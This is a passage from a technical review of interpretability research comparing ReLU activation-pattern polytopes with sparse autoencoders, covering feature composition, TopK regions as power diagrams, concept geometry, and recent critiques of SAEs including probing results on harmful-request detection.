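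Clustering is sparse dictionary learning with cluster centres as the directions and only one dictionary entry active at once (k = 1). A sunny duck therefore needs its own entry, because "duck" and "sunny" can't both be active. Black and colleagues write that this clearly isn't optimal and that they would ideally allow more than one active element. *Codebook Features* (2023) uses discrete entries, as clustering does, but allows a small fraction of them to be active at once.

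### When a combination acts as a new feature

Black and colleagues also replied that if every combination of features interacts differently with the thresholds, then every combination behaves like a different feature, so it makes sense to give each one its own cluster.

The three-neuron network behaves this way if its two inputs stand for a duck and sunshine. Either input alone gives an output of 1, so adding their effects predicts 2 for a duck in sunshine. The actual output is 0, even though the two directions correctly describe the input.

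In a wide layer, each of thousands of neurons has a threshold that divides the 1,024 combinations differently. If the features are in superposition, some of these divisions also come from interference between features that is unrelated to their meanings. In the worst case, every combination has its own activation pattern and its own affine map. The 1,024 clusters would then list the different things the layer does, and the ten-entry dictionary would be short only because it leaves them out.

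Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, put a similar argument into a formula. Leaving out biases, a ReLU layer outputs

m(x) ⊙ Wx,

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and m(x) is the activation pattern. Explaining why the layer produces one output feature and not another requires explaining m(x) in terms of the input features. Sharkey argues that in general the only way to find m(x) is to pass the input through the layer and look, which is circular, and calls the construction of features in such layers non-decomposable.

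For a single neuron, that goes too far. If the input is a sum of features with directions dᵢ and strengths aᵢ, a neuron with weights w and bias b has the pre-activation

b + Σᵢ aᵢ(w · dᵢ).

This is a sum over features, and the neuron is on when the sum is positive. So the dictionary and the weights together determine the pattern. But an MLP layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 such sums, too many for a person to keep track of.

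Sharkey avoided the problem by changing the network. A bilinear layer computes (W₁x) ⊙ (W₂x), so the factor that replaces the activation pattern, W₁x, is linear in the input. The output is a sum of terms that each involve at most two features. Ten features give 55 terms, ten for single features and 45 for pairs, no matter how many of the 1,024 possible combinations occur. Sharkey cites tests on models of about 120 million parameters in which bilinear layers did at least as well as ReLU and GELU layers and only slightly worse than SwiGLU layers. But this approach doesn't help interpret networks that already use thresholds.

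### How nearly the effects add up

The reply succeeds only if features push neurons across their thresholds and the crossings change the output noticeably. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is 2 and each of two features lowers it by 0.3. The neuron stays on, and the two effects add up exactly. If the pre-activation starts at 0.2, either feature alone turns the neuron off and lowers its output by 0.2. Together they also lower it by 0.2, not 0.4. The error is small because the neuron was close to its threshold. Interference matters only if many such errors don't cancel or a few are large.

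*On polytopes*, a post critical of the approach, gives a reason to expect cancellation. If we draw a sine curve by joining randomly chosen points on it with straight lines, we learn almost nothing about the curve from the position of any one joint. Only the density of joints is informative, because a good drawing needs more of them where the curve bends sharply. The post argues that individual polytopes are mostly noise of this kind. If so, far fewer combinations need separate treatment than there are patterns.

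Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) made the most direct measurement in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active SAE entries at one layer of a language model and removed different subsets of them, leaving the rest of the activation vector unchanged. They recorded how each removal affected a behaviour, such as the model's preference for the correct verb form. Sixteen entries have 65,536 subsets, and they sampled 384. They fitted a sum of the entries' individual effects to 256 of these subsets and tested it on the other 128.

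Their main measure is the share of the variation in behaviour that the sum does not explain. In the main comparison, which covered six behaviours in each of three models, the typical share ranged from 1.5 to 8.2 per cent. It was higher at the earliest layers they tested, between about 11 and 32 per cent. Part of the difference arises because a late layer has fewer layers after it in which the effects can interact.

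Ma and colleagues also replaced the 16 contributions with rotated versions that had the same total and spanned the same space. The SAE's own directions had a lower unexplained share in all 18 comparisons. For verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the share was 2.2 per cent for the SAE's directions and 12.0 per cent for the rotated ones. Dictionary entries therefore combine more simply than arbitrary directions do, which is hard to reconcile with the worst case, in which every combination is a new feature.

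Adding features gave a less favourable result. Ma and colleagues took 16 published directions for steering Llama 3.1 8B, each for a different layer, and tried 1,024 combinations on 1,400 multiple-choice questions. The sum of the individual effects left 64 per cent of the variation in accuracy unexplained. Including an effect for each pair reduced this to 39 per cent. Accuracy may exaggerate the problem, since it changes only when one answer overtakes another. Even so, simple addition did poorly in this test, which is closer to introducing a new feature than to removing features that already occurred together.

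These results don't show how much of the remainder comes from neurons switching on or off. In a ReLU network without attention, the remainder would be zero if all the subsets stayed in one polytope, so a positive remainder would prove that some crossed a boundary. In a transformer, attention and layer normalisation also make effects interact. A better test would remove the same features while holding every MLP neuron's on/off state fixed. If most of the remainder disappeared, switching would be its main cause.

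In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained one SAE on the input of a single MLP block and another on its output, then measured how the strength of an output entry changes with that of an input entry. In Pythia-410m, a small language model, most of these relationships were linear. When they lowered the input entry by 1, the slope at the original strength almost exactly predicted the size of the change in the output entry for 97.7 per cent of 10 million pairs. This was a large step, since the median strength was 2.5.

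This suggests that changing one feature seldom causes flips that matter, but it doesn't show that effects add up. If an output entry's strength were the product of the strengths of "duck" and "sunny", its graph against either one would be a straight line, with a slope that depended on the other. Their training method, which favours few connections between the two dictionaries, also makes the relationships somewhat straighter than ordinary SAEs do. *SCALAR* (2025) reproduces their formula for the slopes,

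(W_enc W₂) φ′(z) (W₁ W_dec),

where W_dec turns input entries into directions, W_enc reads off the output entries, and φ′(z) holds the slope of each neuron's activation function. With ReLU, φ′(z) is the diagonal matrix with the activation pattern on its diagonal. Changing to dictionary entries therefore doesn't remove the pattern from the calculation, and a table of slopes is exact only within one polytope.

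It would help to know from the weights alone which features a block can distinguish. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers still need a procedure for deciding whether an MLP can distinguish two features whose directions are at an acute angle. In the model the paper studied, two entries for plural nouns had nearly the same effects on everything downstream, so features with separate directions don't necessarily have separate roles.

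### Dictionaries with interaction terms

If pairs account for much of what single features miss, a description could include them without listing every combination. Ten properties have 45 pairs and 120 triples, far fewer than the 1,024 possible combinations. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) built an SAE of this kind, *PolySAE*. Its encoder finds active entries in the usual way, but its decoder adds terms for the products of two or three entries' strengths when it rebuilds the activation vector.

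Their example is "Starbucks". An ordinary SAE can represent it with a dedicated entry, which hides any relation to its parts, or as "star" plus "coffee", which would also describe a text that mentions the two separately. An interaction term can add a direction that appears only when the two combine. Pairs and triples of entries share a small set of these directions, so in GPT-2 small the interaction terms added only 3 per cent more parameters.

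Across four language models, simple classifiers that used the entries' strengths as input scored about 8 per cent better on average than those using ordinary SAEs. The weights of the interaction terms had almost no correlation (0.06) with how often the features occurred together, so these terms don't merely record common pairs. But the error in rebuilding activations stayed about the same, so the experiment gives more support to interaction terms as a way to organise meanings than to the claim that sums of directions miss a large part of the activation vector.

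### Directions in pattern space

The commenter who raised the duck example suggested a way to combine meanings while still using activation patterns. Photographs of sunny days might put the same subset of neurons into the same on/off states, so setting those neurons to those states would make the duck photograph sunnier. Black and colleagues proposed related research that would look for an overcomplete dictionary of activation patterns instead of clustering them.

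In the forum exchange, Sharkey described its entries as directions in "pathway-space", since a pattern over several layers records the route an input takes through them. If each neuron belonged to only one such direction, we could understand the network's function by adding the directions together. But Sharkey strongly expected the directions to share neurons and interact, in which case adding them wouldn't always work. Sharkey didn't yet know how to solve this problem.

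The three-neuron network supports this expectation. The pattern for a duck is 100 and the pattern for sunshine is 010. Their sum is 110, but a duck in sunshine has the pattern 111. Ordinary addition also gives a 2 wherever both patterns have a 1, which isn't a valid on/off state. Counting a neuron as on if either feature turns it on would avoid the 2s, but it would still miss the third neuron, which neither feature turns on alone. It would also wrongly count a neuron as on when one feature turns it on but the other turns it off.

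Editing a pattern can also produce an impossible one. In the example, turning off the first two neurons of 111 gives 001. We can still force neurons into such a state, but we may learn little from the network's response about how it handles real inputs.

Black and colleagues proposed learning a dictionary from the on/off patterns of neurons, but nobody appears to have published one. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) instead makes the dictionary's own entries on or off, which addresses a concern that uninterpretable information is hidden in the exact strength of each SAE entry. It doesn't describe the neurons' thresholds.

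The closest attempt still uses neurons but not binary values. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) collected MLP activations from many tokens in a matrix A and approximated it by a product ZY. Each column of Z is a feature, which assigns positive or negative weights to a limited set of neurons. Y gives each feature's strength for each token. These strengths can't be negative, so features can only be added together to approximate a token's activations.

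In the tested layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, with 100 features per layer, more than three quarters of the features responded more strongly to sentences about their supposed concept than to neutral ones. The features were about as good as those of large public SAEs at detecting concepts and better at steering the model's text towards them. These dictionaries are small compared with SAEs that have millions of entries, so it isn't clear whether the advantage would last at that scale.

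Shafran and colleagues also found reusable parts that clusters lack. Features for the weekdays share a core set of neurons, and each day also has neurons of its own. When they applied the method again to the features, it combined "JavaScript" and "Python" into "programming". Shared neurons are not a problem when adding activations, because two contributions to the same neuron make a larger number. But with on/off patterns, shared neurons are the overlap that led Sharkey to doubt that directions would add.

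## Sparse autoencoders as another way to divide activation space

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) switches its entries on and off to pick the few directions that make up an activation vector. It therefore divides activation space into its own flat-sided regions, with one affine map in each. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows this for several SAE designs. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) shows exactly which regions one of these designs can have.

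### The equations

An SAE with d entries takes an activation vector x of n numbers and computes

z = ρ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The first step, the encoder, gives each entry a pre-activation, and ρ decides which ones to keep. The second step, the decoder, multiplies the direction of each kept entry (a column of W_dec) by the entry's strength and adds up the results to rebuild x. The three common choices of ρ differ in what they keep, and they all set the rest to zero:

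- ReLU keeps every pre-activation above zero.
- JumpReLU keeps every pre-activation above a threshold τ.
- TopK keeps the K largest.

Suppose four entries have pre-activations 0.9, 0.2, −0.4 and 0.6. ReLU keeps the first, second and fourth. JumpReLU with τ = 0.5 keeps the first and fourth, and TopK with K = 1 keeps only the first.

Let S be the set of entries that are on, and P_S the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each entry in S and zeros elsewhere. Then

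x̂ = W_dec P_S(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec.

This is the same formula as for one region of a ReLU network with a single hidden layer, except that P_S replaces D. Each set S therefore has its own affine map. With K = 2, for example, all the vectors that a TopK SAE reconstructs from one region lie in a single plane. The regions are again convex because linear inequalities define them. A ReLU region has one inequality per entry, while a TopK region has one for each pair of a kept entry and a dropped entry, which gives 196 inequalities when d = 100 and K = 2.

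A ReLU SAE can have up to 2ᵈ such sets, and a TopK SAE up to C(d,K), which is 4,950 for d = 100 and K = 2. Some of these regions may be empty, as in any ReLU layer, but nobody could list the rest for a realistic SAE. For the SAE that Budd and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, d = 4,096 and K = 320, so C(d,K) has nearly 500 digits. Researchers avoid the problem by labelling the d entries instead of the regions.

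The three designs also differ at their boundaries. A ReLU entry has zero strength when it switches, so x̂ changes continuously. When a JumpReLU entry switches on, x̂ jumps by τ times that entry's direction. At a TopK boundary, two entries tie at some strength t and one replaces the other, so x̂ jumps by t times the difference between their directions. Neighbouring TopK patterns therefore differ in two positions. *Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth* (2026) derives the same one-for-one swap for routers, the components that choose which k of a model's N expert subnetworks process an input. If x̂ replaces x in the model, later layers receive jumps that the original model didn't have. These jumps are small if the SAE is accurate, because x̂ then stays near x on both sides of the boundary.

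### Regions around the K nearest centres

Budd and colleagues describe the TopK regions as a power diagram. If three post offices stand at the corners of an equilateral triangle and every house is assigned to the nearest one, the plane divides into three wedges that meet in the middle. This division is a Voronoi diagram. A power diagram also gives each centre a weight, which is subtracted from the squared distance, so raising a centre's weight enlarges its region while the boundaries stay straight. With centres at 0 and 4 on a line and no weights, the boundary is at 2. Giving the centre at 0 a weight of 8 moves the boundary to 3.

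In a K-th-order power diagram, each cell belongs to a set of K centres. If every house records its two nearest post offices, there are again three wedges that meet in the middle, but each now lies across one side of the triangle, opposite the third corner. In general, with centres μᵢ and weights αᵢ, the cell of a set S contains every x for which

‖x − μᵢ‖² − αᵢ < ‖x − μⱼ‖² − αⱼ

for all i in S and all j outside it.

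To turn a TopK SAE into such a diagram, take row wᵢ of the encoder as the centre μᵢ, and 2bᵢ + ‖wᵢ‖² as its weight, where bᵢ is the entry's bias. Expanding the square gives

‖x − wᵢ‖² − αᵢ = ‖x‖² − 2(wᵢ · x + bᵢ).

The term ‖x‖² is the same for every entry, so the K centres with the smallest adjusted distance are the K entries with the largest pre-activations. The argument also works backwards, so any K-th-order power diagram gives the weights of an encoder that produces it. (Many implementations also apply a ReLU to the K winners, which adds boundaries wherever a winner would be negative.)

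Every K-th-order diagram is also an ordinary power diagram with one centre per cell, at the average of that cell's K rows. The 100 rows in the example thus fix the centres of all 4,950 cells, whereas a clustering algorithm could put 4,950 centres anywhere. With four rows and K = 2, for instance, the six centres form three pairs that share the same midpoint, one pair being the average of rows 1 and 2 and the average of rows 3 and 4. Six arbitrary centres almost never satisfy this. Budd and colleagues correctly claim that some sets of centres cannot be produced this way, but their example, the corners of a regular hexagon, is mistaken. Four rows at the corners and centre of an equilateral triangle have exactly those averages.

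Since the regions depend only on the encoder, Budd and colleagues also tried training the encoder and decoder in turn. They adjusted the encoder with the decoder fixed, then solved exactly for the best decoder. With little training data, this worked better than ordinary training on MNIST digits, and on Gemma-2-2B when the SAE used ReLU. With TopK on Gemma, it did worse and became unstable at small K.

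### What a shared dictionary costs

K-means clustering is a form of dictionary learning in which the directions are the cluster averages and each activation uses one entry, always with strength 1. Budd and colleagues explain that an SAE also lets strengths vary within a region, allows several entries to be active at once, and produces far more regions than entries.

They then ask how accurate an autoencoder could be if it were free to use any affine map in each region, with Kᵢ code entries in region i. For given regions, the best choice is

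G(x) = x̄ᵢ + Σ (ξ · (x − x̄ᵢ)) ξ.

Here x̄ᵢ is the average of the data in region i, and the sum runs over the region's first Kᵢ principal components ξ, the directions along which those data vary most. If each active code entry adds a penalty λ, a component is worth including when the variance along it exceeds λ. The best Kᵢ therefore increases with the number of dimensions in which the local data vary.

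A TopK SAE can't adapt in this way, because K is the same for every input. Hindupur and colleagues trained SAEs on five artificial clusters with 6 to 126 dimensions. The TopK SAEs explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when K was larger than the cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, which can turn on more entries for some inputs than for others, reached 80 per cent for nearly all clusters.

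But the most accurate autoencoder is hard to interpret. Its first code entry measures the first principal component of whichever region the input is in. Among pictures of dogs that might be the length of the coat, and among pictures of cars the angle of view. With 4,950 regions and two components in each, an interpreter would have to label 9,900 directions and 4,950 averages. The SAE reuses the same 100 directions in every region. In Budd and colleagues' terms, it gives up some accuracy for interpretability. Other researchers have given up some interpretability for accuracy by modelling activations with mixtures of local subspaces.

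Budd and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with 100 points in the plane, drawn from three clusters. The SAE's error fell between those of k-means with three centres and k-means with one principal component added per cluster. This is weak support for the theorem, which compares autoencoders that have the same regions. Their SAE had 80 entries, so with K = 1 and 80 evenly spaced directions it could have rebuilt every point much more accurately than three local lines can. Its intermediate error is therefore a result of how training went.

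The shared entries can also be local. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied concepts whose values lie along a curve, such as the days of the week, which Llama 3.1 8B arranges in a loop. An SAE can represent the loop with a small group of entries that are on for every day and vary in strength, or it can tile the loop, so that each entry responds to one stretch, such as Tuesday and Wednesday. Trained SAEs used an untidy mixture of both. An entry that responds to one stretch marks a place in activation space, much as a polytope group is supposed to. Strengthening that entry pushes the vector off the loop instead of along it to the next day.

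### Concepts as sets of inputs

SAE entries are usually labelled by the inputs that activate them. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turns this practice into a definition. A concept is a set of inputs, and an entry has learned the concept if its active set, the inputs that activate it, matches that set.

The active set of a single entry is often too broad, because it covers several unrelated concepts. A full activation pattern is usually too narrow, because it fixes the state of every entry. Zhang and colleagues propose an intermediate unit, the set of inputs that activate every entry in a small chosen group, regardless of the other entries' states. This set is the intersection of the chosen entries' active sets. In the notation of the monitors for unfamiliar inputs, it is a partial pattern such as 1–1–––, with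 1s for the chosen entries and dashes for the rest.

Under this definition, whether an entry is polysemantic depends on the available vocabulary, because its active set is already a concept, though people may have no word for it. Zhang and colleagues cite an argument by Nick Cammarata, one of the curve-detector researchers, that the InceptionV1 neuron for cats and the fronts of cars responds to a shape they share.

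### When a few entries can pick out a concept

Two theorems characterize which concepts the entries of a ReLU SAE can separate from all the other data. They assume finitely many concepts, each a closed and bounded set, and place no restrictions on the encoder's weights. They show that suitable entries exist, but not that training will find them. Let C be the concept and D the rest of the data. The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex shape that contains it.

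- One entry can separate C from D exactly when the convex hull of C doesn't meet the convex hull of D, including its edge.
- A finite group of entries can do so exactly when the convex hull of C doesn't meet D itself, including its limit points.

The first condition follows because the active set of a ReLU entry is a half-space. If one flat boundary has all of C on one side and all of D on the other, it also separates their convex hulls. In the second case, each point of D must be excluded by at least one entry, and different entries can exclude different points. But an intersection of half-spaces is convex, so if it contains C, it also contains the convex hull of C.

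Suppose the concept C is a disc of radius 1 at the origin, and four other concepts are equal discs centred 4 units to the north, south, east and west. Any half-plane that contains C also contains at least one of the other discs, so no single entry can isolate C. Four entries can, if their active sets are x₁ < 2, x₁ > −2, x₂ < 2 and x₂ > −2, because C is the only one of the five concepts that lies in all four sets. Each entry is polysemantic, since its active set includes C and three other concepts, but the group has only one meaning.

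If one concept is a ring and another fills its hole, ReLU entries can pick out the inner concept without the ring, but no number of them can pick out the ring without the inner concept, because the ring's convex hull covers the hole. The active set of a TopK entry, however, need not be convex. For example, with K = 2 and pre-activations of 1, x + 2 and 2 − x, the first entry is active at x = −2 and x = 2 but not at x = 0, where the other two pre-activations are larger.

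A group of entries that separates the available data may still include large empty areas around the concept, so Zhang and colleagues also bound the error over the whole space. For a smooth convex concept in r dimensions, the error of the best group of m entries shrinks at least as fast as m to the power −2/(r − 1). Halving this bound takes twice as many entries in three dimensions and 2⁵⁰ times as many in 101 dimensions.

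### Groups of entries in practice

Hindupur and colleagues had tested single entries on a similar layout. They placed six clusters around the origin, 60 degrees apart and alternately at distances of 1 and 3. They scored each entry by F1, which combines the share of the entry's active inputs that belong to a cluster with the share of that cluster the entry covers. A perfect match scores 1. A half-plane around an inner cluster also includes at least one outer cluster, which limits F1 to about two thirds. The ReLU and JumpReLU entries scored at most 0.5 on an inner cluster and 1 on an outer one. Their own SAE, SpaDE, which compares distances to learned points, scored 1 on both.

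Zhang and colleagues kept the standard SAE designs but combined their entries. They ranked the entries by F1 for a given concept, then intersected the active sets of the top two, the top three, and so on. They used artificial clusters, Imagenette (photographs from ten ImageNet classes) and Yelp review sentences labelled with one to five stars. For the real data, the SAEs took embeddings as input, which are vectors that an existing model computes for each image or sentence.

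| Concept | SAE | F1 of best single entry | F1 of best group | Entries in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrounded cluster | ReLU | 0.405 | 0.887 | 7 |
| Surrounded cluster | TopK | 0.441 | 0.958 | 3 |
| Imagenette: tench (a fish) | ReLU | 0.446 | 0.768 | 5 |
| Yelp: one star | ReLU | 0.541 | 0.590 | 3 |

The gain for one-star reviews is small, perhaps partly because each sentence is labeled with the rating of its whole review, and even an angry review may contain neutral sentences. The tench result is more surprising. The tench was the easiest class to separate from the others with a flat boundary, so its geometry didn't obviously require five entries. But the trained dictionary had no single entry that fitted the tench well, and combining entries made up for this.

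Across the ten image classes and five star ratings, 13 of the 15 concepts got their best ReLU score from a group. This slightly overstates the advantage of groups, since the search includes groups of one and so can never do worse than a single entry. When Zhang and colleagues compared ReLU and TopK SAEs, a single TopK entry gave the best score for 12 of the 15 concepts. A TopK entry is active only if its value is among the k largest, so its active set already has boundaries that a ReLU SAE needs several entries to form. Using more entries doesn't always help, because in very sparse SAEs each entry may cover a different part of a concept, and intersecting them loses most of it.

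The last experiment used 36 public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and 168,964 tokens, with concepts such as "begins with b". For each letter, Zhang and colleagues took the entry with the smallest active set that covered 70 per cent of the letter's tokens. Only 5 per cent of these active sets nearly matched the letter's tokens. The one for b also contained "getBean" and "listBox", which suggests that the SAE had learned something closer to "b near the start".

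Intersections of two entries worked better as new concepts, and a simple rule described 31 per cent of them well. For example, an entry for forms of "add" and another for sorting verbs overlapped in "add", "insert" and "delete". When Zhang and colleagues instead took the inputs for which one entry was on and another was off, a rule fitted only 1 to 4 per cent of the resulting sets. Some intersections were meaningless, even though their entries were on together 18 times as often as expected by chance.

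The difference between "on" and "off" matters for activation patterns because Hamming distance counts both states equally. In an SAE, nearly all entries are off for any given input, so it makes sense that an off entry gives little information. The neurons of a language model are often on for a much larger share of inputs, so the result may not hold for them.

### The interpreter's regions and the network's own

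An SAE's regions and the polytopes of the 2022 proposal come from the same kind of mathematics, but from different networks. The boundaries of an SAE's regions are set by its encoder, which a researcher trains, while the boundaries of the polytopes are set by the thresholds of the network under study. The Yelp experiment is an extreme case because its embeddings come from an OpenAI model whose weights are not public. Zhang and colleagues could draw the SAE's regions without knowing anything about that model's neurons.

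An SAE's region boundaries need not match the network's. For example, a ReLU SAE on the input space of the three-neuron network with output h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ could have two entries, one for x₁ and one for x₂. Where both inputs are positive, this SAE has a single region and reconstructs every input perfectly, but the network has two regions, 110 and 111. The network's output rises with the inputs in 110 and falls in 111. A TopK SAE with the same entries and K = 1 has a boundary along x₁ = x₂, so it puts (0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3) in different regions, even though the network applies the same map to both and outputs 0.5 each time.

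The maps inside the regions also describe different things. A polytope's map gives the output of the network's next layers, while an SAE's map is trained to reproduce its input. A difference between the maps of two SAE regions is therefore not evidence that the network treats the inputs in them differently. The argument by Black and colleagues depends on both similar vectors and similar treatment by the network, and an SAE region provides evidence only about the vectors.

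The polytope proposal also depends on an interpreter's choice of clustering algorithm, but partial patterns could replace clustering. Zhang and colleagues note that their definitions also apply to a network's own neurons, although they tested only SAEs. In a layer of 3,072 neurons, a partial pattern that requires five particular neurons to be on and ignores the rest would group an enormous number of polytopes into one convex region with at most five flat sides. This region can be described briefly and without using Hamming distance.

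A region defined by a partial activation pattern, like other merged regions, would generally not have a single affine map. The partial pattern predicts the network's behaviour only if the neurons it leaves out have little effect on the output.

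## How the field turned to sparse dictionaries

In December 2022, less than three months after the polytope proposal appeared, three of its authors published *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, 2022). In this early test, they used sparse autoencoders to try to recover features in superposition, since classical methods can't find them all.

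They first built artificial activation vectors from known features, with twice as many features as dimensions. Each vector was a weighted sum of a few feature directions. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. They then trained an SAE to rebuild the vectors, with an L1 penalty on the total strength of its active entries. The training did not reward finding the original directions, but the SAE found nearly all of them. This held over almost a tenfold range of penalties and with dictionaries one to eight times as large as the true set of features.

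The method did much worse on a real network, a small six-layer transformer. Dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different features, which suggests that at least some of them were wrong. Sharkey later suspected that the researchers had trained these dictionaries too briefly. The researchers also worried that extracting the features of the largest models might take more computation than training them did. A follow-up, *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report* (2023), brought the results for a tiny language model closer to those for artificial data. *Replication* (2023) repeated the artificial-data experiment with public code and lists other replications, including one by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic.

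This work kept the polytope proposal's aim of finding parts with one meaning, but it did not use the network's thresholds to find them. An ordinary SAE is trained only on activation vectors, so its training ignores how later layers treat them. It also assumes that a direction means the same thing at every strength, which the cougar experiment had challenged.

The L1 penalty also makes SAEs underestimate strengths, as a commenter on the December report showed with a simple example. Suppose an SAE has one entry, the true strength is 2, and the loss is the squared error plus the strength x that the SAE assigns. Then (2 − x)² + x is smallest at x = 1.5, so the SAE with the lowest loss outputs 1.5 instead of 2. If a later neuron switches on at 1.7, the original vector activates it but the reconstruction doesn't. Near a polytope boundary, a small error in strength can therefore change the activation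 pattern.

### Parts that researchers could label and add

Two projects in 2023 made SAEs popular. Sharkey supervised the first, in which Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that a scalable method without labels can resolve superposition in language models. In the second, Anthropic researchers trained dictionaries of up to about 131,000 entries on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons.

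There are too many entries to label by hand, so researchers automated the labelling. A language model reads passages that activate an entry and proposes a label. A second step then tests whether the label predicts where the entry will be active in other passages. One could label polytope groups the same way, but unlike SAE entries, they provide no direction for steering the model's output. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* uses SAEs for steering and calls them the most successful class of interpreter models so far.

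SAEs were also easier to scale than the clustering in the polytope paper. Black and colleagues grouped patterns using a matrix of Hamming distances between tokens. For 8 billion tokens, that matrix would cover about 3 × 10¹⁹ pairs. An SAE trains on small batches without comparing tokens with each other, though some other clustering algorithms avoid the matrix too. By 2024, OpenAI had an SAE with 16 million entries for GPT-4 (cited in Sharkey and colleagues' survey), and Anthropic had one with 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet.

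By April 2024, Sharkey's own research plans centred on SAEs. Sharkey still held that nonlinearity matters, but judged methods by the accuracy and length of their descriptions. Sharkey thought polytope descriptions were much too long, even if they captured a network's nonlinear structure better than directions do. Sharkey blamed the clustering for this and had given up on it, but left open whether a more compositional way of grouping polytopes might work.

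Part of that claim soon reappeared in the design of SAEs. Braun, Sharkey and others trained SAEs whose reconstructions also had to reproduce the model's later activations and output. This favours directions that affect the network's behaviour, and it produced a smaller dictionary that explained as much of that behaviour. The polytope argument also required both similar vectors and similar treatment by the network. However, these SAEs still use one global list of directions, with no stated range in which each is valid.

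### A passing mention in the 2025 survey

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a survey Sharkey led with at least 28 co-authors from across the field, calls sparse dictionary learning the most popular way to decompose networks and discusses its limits at length. It cites the polytope paper only in passing, as a reason to doubt the strong hypothesis that networks represent everything linearly. Sharkey and colleagues write that spline theory, the mathematics behind polytopes, hasn't yet yielded objects that researchers can use to interpret networks.

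That is a fair judgement about usefulness. The survey doesn't discuss whether polytope boundaries limit where an SAE's directions are valid, though this is the 2022 argument's most direct challenge to dictionaries.

### Probes that beat dictionaries

In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that it was giving fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had reasoned that SAEs should help with a practical task if they find a model's real concepts. For the task, they chose detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including those disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

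Researchers trained detectors of harmful requests on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. The standard method, a linear probe, which uses labelled examples to learn one direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar examples. The best single entry in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) couldn't fit the training data. A combination of about 20 entries fitted the training data and did well on similar examples, but was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

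When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, the probe also did worse on unfamiliar examples. The reconstructions had evidently lost some of the information the probe needed.

None of this favours polytopes. A linear probe is itself a direction, and this one kept working on jailbreaks it wasn't trained on. The result counts against the directions the dictionary learned, but it is fairly good evidence that a global direction can be enough for this concept.

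Smith and colleagues also mention a flaw much closer to the polytope argument, which is that weak activations of an SAE entry often don't seem interpretable, even when strong ones do. If so, the entry's direction has a clear meaning only above some strength. Black and colleagues had suggested such a lower limit when they found a shell of densely packed polytope boundaries between activation vectors and the origin. But interference from other features could also make weak activations noisy, without any neuron crossing a threshold. Telling these explanations apart would require checking whether the meaning fades at the strength where neurons in later layers switch on or off.

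Other researchers reported results similar to DeepMind's. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match SAEs at several tasks where SAEs had looked promising, such as spotting misleading patterns in a dataset. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that their early successes kept disappearing once they found a strong baseline.

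### Dictionaries for random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, questioned the evidence that SAE entries are interpretable. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model then labelled 100 entries from each SAE and used each label to judge which tokens in a passage activate that entry.

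For the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. A control that gave each occurrence of a word a fresh random vector scored close to chance. In the random networks, a word always starts from the same vector, so a dictionary entry can specialise in that word and be easy to label even though the network has learned nothing.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores did not capture. In trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of abstract features, while in random models they mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The gap in scores between trained and random models was also larger for small models, and two earlier studies, of a one-layer transformer and of models that play chess, had found that SAEs do clearly better on trained networks. A high score for labels is weak evidence of learned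 features, but these results suggest that SAEs do find some structure that comes from training.

This problem applies at least as much to the clusters of activation patterns in GPT-2, which also had no untrained network as a control. A random network might well produce a cluster of "http" and "https".

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raised a similar doubt using random dictionaries instead of random networks. It compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which either the directions or the way entries switch on was fixed at random. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. On artificial data, three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features while explaining about 71 per cent of the variance. The 2022 success with artificial data evidently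 depended on how simple those data were.

### What would count as a fair test?

Sam Marks, who had used SAEs to stop a classifier from relying on gender, replied that the DeepMind experiment tested the wrong claim. Even a perfect decomposition of a model's activations might not help a detector generalise, because a detector that uses only a few clear concepts isn't necessarily more reliable than one that uses everything. Marks argued that a fairer test would let people read the dictionary entries' labels and decide which entries a detector may use. The gender experiment had worked this way, without needing examples labelled by gender. Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words also did well on that task, so the task had been easier than it seemed.

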